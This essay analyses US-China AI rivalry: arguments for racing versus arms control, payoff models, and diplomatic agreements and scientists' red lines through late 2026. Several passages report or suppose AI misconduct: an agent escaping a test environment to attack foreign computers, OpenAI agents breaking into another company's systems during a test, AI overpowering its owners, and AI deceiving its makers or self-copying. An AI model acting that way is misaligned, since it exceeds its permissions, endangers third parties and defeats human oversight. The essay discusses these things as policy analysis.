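Dodge and Hochberg think China wants arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. Inspectors would have little chance of proving that Chinese companies were doing so. They can count missiles, but they would see the same machines whether an AI model was drafting a legal brief, writing fraudulent emails or helping design proteins. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and that the section's ideas came from a conversation with the model. This does not make the argument worse, but the argument should not count as a finding by verification specialists.

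Aschenbrenner makes a different objection, that a ban on superintelligence would be unstable because a country could gain so much by cheating. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so neither could have dominated the other by secretly building a few more. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be more like an agreement to give up all nuclear weapons, under which a country that secretly built some would have a huge advantage.

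Katzke and Futerman concede that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. They draw on research by Jane Vaynman and other political scientists into why arms control is rare. Monitoring has to show that a country is complying without exposing its military secrets. This is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and when the technology is not in use throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. A project to build superintelligence might meet both, because it would need exceptionally large data centres that satellites could detect, and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices in chips could provide further checks.

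This reply is good for now but may not last. Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or get the same results with fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Large data centres also serve ordinary customers, and satellite pictures cannot show what the chips inside are doing. An agreement might delay superintelligence by several years, but probably could not prevent it forever.

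Dodge and Hochberg's recommendation also requires governments to keep track of chips. They want worldwide controls on hardware and cloud access, and complain that the present ones are evaded. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Better tracking would help both to prevent such evasion and to verify a treaty, though the second would be harder. The United States can refuse to sell a machine without entering China, but a treaty would require it to know about machines already there, including Chinese-made ones.

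Their main historical example is a failure of enforcement. After the First World War, the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating its arms limits but lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have solved that problem. A treaty on AI would need governments that were prepared to act when they caught someone cheating.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's main argument starts from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power and China's leaders understood this, they would see an American project as a threat to their country's existence. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, a short version of the argument published in AI Frontiers, describes their choice as one between permanent subordination and military action.

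They would have to act before the project succeeded, since afterwards it would be too late. They might use cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories, in the hope that the United States would not risk a nuclear war in return. The United States could race without much danger of this only under one of three conditions:

- China does not understand what superintelligence could do. In that case China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
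- The United States keeps its project secret. This is unlikely, because other countries could notice the construction, the demand for electricity and the movements of researchers.
- China expects to win, or at least thinks it has a good chance. The race would then be very close, and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

American security measures create a similar difficulty. The United States loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal the AI, but stopping them gives China a stronger reason to attack.

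If AI could bring decisive power, losing control of it would also be more dangerous. An AI that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's army too. To give one country a decisive advantage before others caught up, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, and the faster it improved, the less time its makers would have to test it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it.

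Rendall and colleagues make a similar case but are less sure about war. They doubt that leaders would risk a nuclear exchange over something that looked harmless and many of them still considered science fiction. Cyberattacks might also fail to stop a project. But the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and China might do the same if it saw an American intelligence explosion under way. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

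A supporter of racing could reply that American nuclear weapons would deter China, as they have until now. This is a serious reply, but it is in tension with the case for racing. If fear of retaliation would stop China from attacking a project that threatened its survival, the same fear might stop a country with superintelligence from attacking China, which would make superintelligence less decisive than supporters of racing suppose.

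Aschenbrenner saw much of this danger and wrote that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". His solution is for the United States to have a large lead. A two-year lead would let it pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its AI safe, but a two-month lead would not. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

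Rendall and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the plan. It assumes that China would not attack as its defeat became certain, even though it would then have the most reason to do so. It also assumes that the American government would use its lead to make AI safer. President Trump has since had a chance to do that, but in September 2026 he refused the slowdown that leading AI companies wanted, because he feared losing ground to China. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that a lead of half a year is shorter than the one he had in mind. But a lead that short puts the United States in the close race he warned against, and his essay gives little guidance on running such a race safely.

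In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark likewise argued that Amodei's strategy was against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences. Amodei's position has changed somewhat. In January 2026 he said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons. By September he was among the company leaders who supported a coordinated slowdown.

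### When would restraint pay?

A careful government might still decide to build superintelligence, as one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10%. The example leaves out the risk that building would start a war, which would strengthen the case for an agreement.

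Katzke and Futerman think the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer to hold back if the other did, and would race only if it expected the other to race. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If p is the probability that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. With payoffs like these, even quite poor verification could be good enough.

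Someone who favors racing would object to the payoff of zero for holding back while the rival races. That is only slightly worse than the payoff when both race, and anyone who fears permanent totalitarian rule will think it should be far worse. If it is −50 and the other payoffs stay the same, holding back is better only if p is above 86%. Verification would then have to be good, though not perfect. If the person who favors racing thinks winning alone is worth more than 10, racing is better however trustworthy the other country is.

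Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept, in which each country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, since cooperation would bring benefits of its own. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters.

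The conclusion depends mostly on that last change. Without it, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so it has no reason to hold back. The argument therefore requires cooperation to be both possible and valuable, which Dodge and Hochberg deny. The risks of a race make restraint more attractive, but they do not by themselves make it safe. A committed supporter of racing can best object at this point, by accepting that a race would be terrible but arguing that trusting Beijing would be worse.

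### Keeping a lead without a sprint

The United States could also try to stay ahead while negotiating. It would keep limiting China's access to advanced chips but start talks now, whereas Aschenbrenner proposes waiting until the United States has won. Dodge and Hochberg's account of China's motives gives this approach some support, since a country that is behind has a reason to want limits that apply to both sides. But China may see the chip controls as proof that the United States wants to win and will use the talks to hold China back. The Cambridge critics could probably accept controls that bought time for an agreement, but hardly ones meant to secure permanent dominance, because they think that aim is what makes a race likely.

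Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put figures on his argument that safety rules would barely affect the American lead. In 2025 he estimated that a company would spend about $25 million on the tests required by new state laws and bills, roughly a thousandth of the cost of training a leading model, which might soon reach $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that delays and paperwork would bring the share closer to 1%, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of rules. With that 2% added, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one 9.8 times as large.

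Chip sales matter far more by his figures. He cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. If Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the ratio would fall to about two. Washington approved sales of H200 chips, but Beijing has since kept most of them out of mainland China, so the sales have probably not had that effect. Even so, the comparison weakens the case of people who oppose safety rules for the sake of the race while favouring chip sales to China.

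Alexander thinks other rules could do more damage. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to carry out yearly assessments of the AI they use for decisions. Such rules could slow AI adoption, which is China's strongest area. He also thinks safety rules could help the United States compete, for example by making companies protect their models from theft. Devices that report a chip's location could stop smuggling and later help monitor a pause.

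The Cambridge authors could accept his conclusion about safety rules without accepting that there is a race. But it would not fully satisfy them, because his figures cover only the cost of tests and reports. If a test showed that a model was too dangerous to develop further, the company would have to stop, which could cost much more than 2%.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the United States and China deter each other from building superintelligence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the plan, each country would threaten to disable the other's project through sabotage, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. Schmidt and Wang had both called on America to win the AI race, so even prominent supporters of competition have sought an alternative to an all-out race. But a government could attack a data centre after misjudging what was inside,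 and the threat would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about the plan. The Cambridge authors fear a race because it could lead to war, so it would be hard for them to support a plan that accepts some of that risk to prevent a race.

Colin Kahl's view is easier to reconcile with theirs. According to the subtitle of *The Myth of the AI Race*, neither country can achieve "true tech dominance". Kahl expects the United States and China to become unequal AI powers. American companies would lead in the most advanced models and computing power, while Chinese companies might lead in cheap AI for the rest of the world and in robots and factories. In an earlier article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including ones to bring AI into the economy and into national security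 organisations.

Kahl wants the United States to prepare for a long competition while working with China on the risks they share. He also worries that selling China high-end chips will help it gain ground. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers rivalry inevitable for now, could accept nearly all of this. They would probably still disagree about how much chip controls damage trust. But Kahl's forecast assumes that AI will not suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, so it will not reassure someone who expects an intelligence explosion.

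Even someone who thinks the United States should race has a reason to share some safety research with China. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. It could do this without trusting Soviet leaders, because they had their own interest in keeping the bombs out of a rogue officer's control. AI is a harder case, because a method that makes a model obey its makers may also make it more useful to them. A supporter of racing could therefore agree to share ways of detecting dangerous models but not the best ways of controlling them.

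## How much have the United States and China cooperated on AI?

By December 2026 the United States and China had signed several general statements about AI, held official talks on it at least twice and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. They had not agreed on any rule that would stop either country from building a particular AI system. The closest thing to such a rule concerns the use of AI in war, and only the United States has publicly described it as an agreement.

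### Statements from 2023 to 2025

Britain invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some British politicians. China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together and to write safety policies, which could differ from country to country. The declaration set no standard or deadline, so a government could comply without changing what it was already doing.

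It did lead to some joint work. Governments at the summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Yi Zeng, one of the Chinese co-authors of the 2020 Cambridge paper, sat on its advisory panel. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed a separate list of voluntary safety commitments there.

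The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The American one, in March, called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The Chinese one, in July, called for helping developing countries build and use the technology. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI, so each government could support the other's priority while committing itself to almost nothing. In February 2026, however, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, and the United States was one of the two countries that voted against it.

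The Biden administration held one round of official talks with China on AI, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks six months earlier at a summit in California. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. Both sides spoke politely of the meeting afterwards, but it produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That August, after the Chinese diplomat Wang Yi met Jake Sullivan in Beijing, a Chinese press release indicated that there would be a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. It did not take place while Biden was president. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds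 it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks after Geneva.

At their last meeting, in Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the most specific commitment of these years. Both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. But the statement does not define control or include a way to check compliance, and it probably changed nothing in American practice, because the Pentagon had made a similar promise on its own in 2022.

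That September, two months before Lima, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a document on military AI at a conference in Seoul. Like the Lima agreement, it called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it. The document covered many other matters, so China may have objected to something else in it. Xi may also have preferred to make the promise directly to an American president, who might offer something in return. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* notes that little further cooperation followed. When the same series of conferences produced a new statement in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign.

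At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and about 60 other signatories backed a statement in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to warn other governments against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. His warning damaged cooperation more than the refusal to sign did, since the statement contained no specific commitments. A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed another general declaration.

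Experts outside government were more active than officials in this period. In October 2025 a group of American and Chinese specialists finished a round of talks on the digital economy, including AI and chips, in which they discussed proposals for more dialogue between their governments. Their *Consensus Agreement* (NCUSCR, 2025) describes the relationship as a mixture of "interdependence, competition, cooperation, and rivalry".

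### Bernie Sanders and Scott Bessent

In the spring of 2026, appearing in public with Chinese AI experts was still politically risky in Washington. After Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", according to Transformer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the criticism, writing on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

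About a week after the panel, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were weighing official talks on AI, with Bessent leading for the United States. Soon afterward, in Beijing with President Trump, he told CNBC that he would discuss AI "guardrails" with China. His explanation, quoted in The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026), was that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced AI industry.

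Bessent's two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because he objected to China helping to set the rules but was willing to discuss dangers with a China he considered weaker. Sanders went further and called for regulation. But critics attacked him partly for the people he associated with, and a legislator watching that would have learned to leave contact with Chinese scientists to the president's envoys. Most of what the Cambridge critics recommend depends on such contact.

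Meanwhile, fear of hacking had grown. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out on the eve of the Beijing summit that American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Bessent had warned that criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. Carnegie expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. A model built in either country could then cause serious damage in the other, even if neither government wanted it to.

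Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on May 19, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Neither leader had yet said what the dialogue would cover.

### Trade negotiators take over

Diplomats and technology officials had run the Geneva talks, but in 2026 both governments gave the AI talks to their trade negotiators. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was because the trade teams had met so often that theirs was the steadiest channel available. As a result, the analysis said, the AI talks were likely to focus more on trade, with export controls on the agenda.

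Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) had recommended nearly the opposite in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They advise the two governments to keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. They want a modest exchange of technical practice on cybersecurity, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and unreliable systems. Citing the failure at Geneva, they also recommend that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts.

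Trade negotiations were probably a better place to start discussing AI safety than separate talks like those in Geneva. Nobody powerful needed the Geneva talks to continue, and they stopped after one meeting. Trade negotiators have to keep meeting because businesses in both countries are waiting for the results. But in a trade negotiation, either side can hold back cooperation on safety to get something else, such as chips or lower tariffs. Trade talks are also a poor place to compare methods of testing a model.

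Neither government has an obvious office to do that comparison. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with a role in overseeing advanced AI, but none is clearly responsible for testing models or for talks with China. It describes a similar problem in Beijing. According to Ferguson, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American centre that evaluates models, has a budget of $10 million, which is less than a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn.

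### What the leaders agreed in September

The talks took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Reuters had reported the plan in July, and Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that they would be the first AI talks under Trump. A few days beforehand, Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides, CCTV News reported. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's commerce ministry devoted one sentence to AI and several to tariffs and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

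After Xi's visit, each government published a list of what the leaders had agreed to. Both lists include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by the end of November, and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Because the lists match, this is the best-documented agreement on AI between the countries since the nuclear statement of 2024.

The two governments' accounts use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list, published in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. This difference is minor, but because the governments publish separate accounts of the agreement,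 they can also differ over more important words.

The incident channel may be the most useful part. If an AI agent broke out of an American company's test environment and began attacking Chinese computers, Chinese officials would see an attack from the United States and have to guess whether the US government had ordered it. A quick message could stop them from retaliating. The danger is real, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

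Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was set up in 1963 because urgent messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The hotline gave the two governments a way to talk but did not require them to say anything. They did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of certain events, such as an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The AI channel resembles the 1963 arrangement. Berkowitz reports that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what each side would have to tell the other.

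A government can also decline to answer, as China did in February 2023 when the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese list of September 2026 touches on this problem, adding that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Despite the agreement, Trump said during the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails for American companies because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

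### Shenzhen and the promise about military AI

On November 10, Bessent described his plans for the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said one purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists the testing methods and the alert channel among the dialogue's aims.

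Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the principle that, with military AI, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called this one of the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

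If both sides mean it, the promise goes well beyond the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons. But Bessent said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not if an officer had ordered the operation. The Pentagon already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, so American officials could easily argue that they already keep the promise.

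The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention an agreement on military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is a wish about AI in general. Both governments recorded the nuclear promise in 2024, but until Beijing confirms the new one, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

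The leaders also disagreed in Shenzhen about global AI rules. Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two held hands and hugged briefly, while disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

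By the start of December, the two countries had held one confirmed round of talks. It is less certain that they held another in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's account of the summit does not describe a session on AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's organisation for the rest of the world

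China is also trying to build an international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang offered Shanghai as its headquarters and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China presents the organisation as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries get access to AI, which was the theme of its UN resolution a year earlier.

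The United States has little reason to join. The Trump administration told the UN in September 2025 that it rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, and it would find an organisation based in Shanghai even less attractive. Other countries are more receptive to Chinese offers. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration sought the September talks because Americans were alarmed by this success.

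That claim flatters Beijing, and the timing is evidence against it, because Trump and Xi had agreed to talk in May. But it does fit Bessent's worry about who sets the global standard. The proposed organisation may help countries with few AI researchers of their own. It has so far produced no cooperation between China and the United States, and it gives each of them a group of partners to organise against the other.

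### Agreements among scientists

Scientists have agreed on much more than their governments have. The best-known meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading researchers from China and the West. The first took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The participants, who included Bengio, Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, recommended that AI developers and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

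At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five "red lines" for AI systems. An AI should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and it should not seek power by improper means. It should not carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, deceive its makers or help people make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

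No government has adopted the list of red lines as law. The one on self-improvement already looks hard to maintain, because companies in both countries now openly want AI to do more to build its successors. They could say that humans approve each step, which the wording would allow. The list is still useful to officials, who can borrow a text that respected scientists from both countries have accepted.

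Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries drew up around a conference in April 2025. They included people from leading American companies, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The document sets research priorities for building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It leaves policy aside, which probably helped so many people to sign. For Ó hÉigeartaigh, it continued the kind of exchange that he and Zeng had organised in their own workshops.

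The Singapore Consensus suggests research topics for laboratories, but it provides no money and assigns no tasks. Statements by scientists also don't prove that their governments agree. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a Chinese researcher who signs one has official permission, which would make the signature a useful signal of the government's position, or is only expressing a personal view.

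### Which safety research can rivals share?

A government that wants to reduce shared risks still has to decide what to tell its rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways in which joint research could backfire. It could speed up dangerous AI in general, help the rival more than its own side, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by slipping a hidden flaw into shared software.

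They then apply these tests to four kinds of research:

- **Verification** means checking what a developer has done without learning its secrets. The researchers consider this one of the most suitable areas for cooperation, because both sides have to trust a method before either can rely on it.
- **Protocols** are agreed procedures, such as when to report an incident or what a developer should do if a test goes badly. These are also fairly safe to share, since they describe conduct and say little about how to build a model.
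- **Infrastructure** includes tools for identifying AI agents and managing how they deal with one another. The risks depend on the tool. A shared system could also contain a weakness that one side had put there on purpose.
- **Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do. Sharing a test of whether a model follows instructions is mostly harmless, but a thorough test of whether it can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

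Verification is the least familiar of the four. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in 2023 in which a developer would record digital fingerprints of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would later rerun some of the intervals, chosen at random, and check the results against the developer's record. If a developer had faked 1% of the intervals, inspectors who reran 300 of them would catch it about 95% of the time. American and Chinese researchers could develop such a method together on small public models, without either side revealing anything about its best systems. The method would not find chips that a country had hidden from the inspectors, which is the harder part of the problem.

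Methods of controlling AI are riskier to share, because they can also make AI products better. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly to make AI do what people want. Five years later, OpenAI used the technique to help turn a language model into ChatGPT.

Fear of hacking restarted the talks, but hacking is an awkward subject for cooperation. If an American model found a flaw in software that banks in both countries use, telling China would let Chinese banks repair it, but would also let Chinese hackers use it against anyone who had not yet done so. The two governments could more safely agree on a procedure, such as warning the software's maker first and each other a set number of days later.

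Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models covers more than one of the study's categories. Officials could describe how they run tests, who must see the results and what happens after a failure without revealing much. They should be more careful with the test questions and the techniques for bringing out a model's full capabilities. A list of the ways testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone planning to attack it.

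The study's classification is reasoned, but it could be wrong in particular cases. Two of its authors worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues, so they had an interest in showing that cooperation was possible. But the study gives sceptics specific reasons to refuse some projects, and it is more useful to an official than a general appeal for or against working with China.

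### Understanding, fear and bargaining

In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped that better mutual understanding would lead to trust, and trust to cooperation, but the official talks did not come about that way. Unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua began in 2019, yet the governments met only once before 2026, in Geneva. Official talks resumed in 2026, within months of a leap in AI's ability to hack, at a summit where the leaders were also discussing tariffs. There is little sign that trust had grown. Xiao, who works at the Tsinghua centre, calls for cooperation "despite mutual distrust" in the title of an article.

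Bargaining between leaders mattered at nearly every step. The Geneva talks, the nuclear statement, the 2026 dialogue and the incident channel all came out of summits. The September 2026 AI agreement was part of a package with tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade, the extension of an earlier trade truce and two pandas for Atlanta. Leaders who want a successful summit need things to announce, and talks about AI require giving up less than most concessions do.

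In Ferguson's comparison with the early 1960s, fear also came before understanding. The superpowers nearly went to war over Cuba five years after Henry Kissinger described the dangers of nuclear brinkmanship in a book, and they signed treaties limiting their arsenals only later. Ferguson wants the United States and China to reach a new détente based on AI arms control, presumably without going through a similar crisis first.

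The experts' influence is easier to see in the content of the governments' agreement than in its timing. Pre-release testing, human control and preparation for emergencies all appeared in scientists' statements before Bessent talked about them. Officials who suddenly had to fill an agenda could use these ideas, which already had Chinese and American supporters. Supplying ideas in this way is the more modest role for experts in the theory of epistemic communities, and it is plausible here. But nobody has shown that Bessent or He took the ideas from the scientists, and anyone worried about dangerous models might think of testing them.

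Talk of an AI race seems to have hurt some of the people who wanted cooperation. Samm Sacks was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anonymous remark, but the Cambridge critics had predicted this kind of harm. The attacks on Sanders are an American counterpart.

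But the American government that talked of dominance also agreed to the dialogue, so talk of a race has not prevented this limited cooperation. Bessent sees no contradiction in racing with China and warning it about accidents. In one CNBC interview, he praised the promise on military AI and said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Cooperation that rests on fear and bargaining can disappear when either changes. Officials may lose interest if hackers never carry out the attack on banks that Bessent worries about, and a quarrel over tariffs could close a channel that trade negotiators run. So far the channel has survived one serious dispute. Xi met Trump even though China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule that week.
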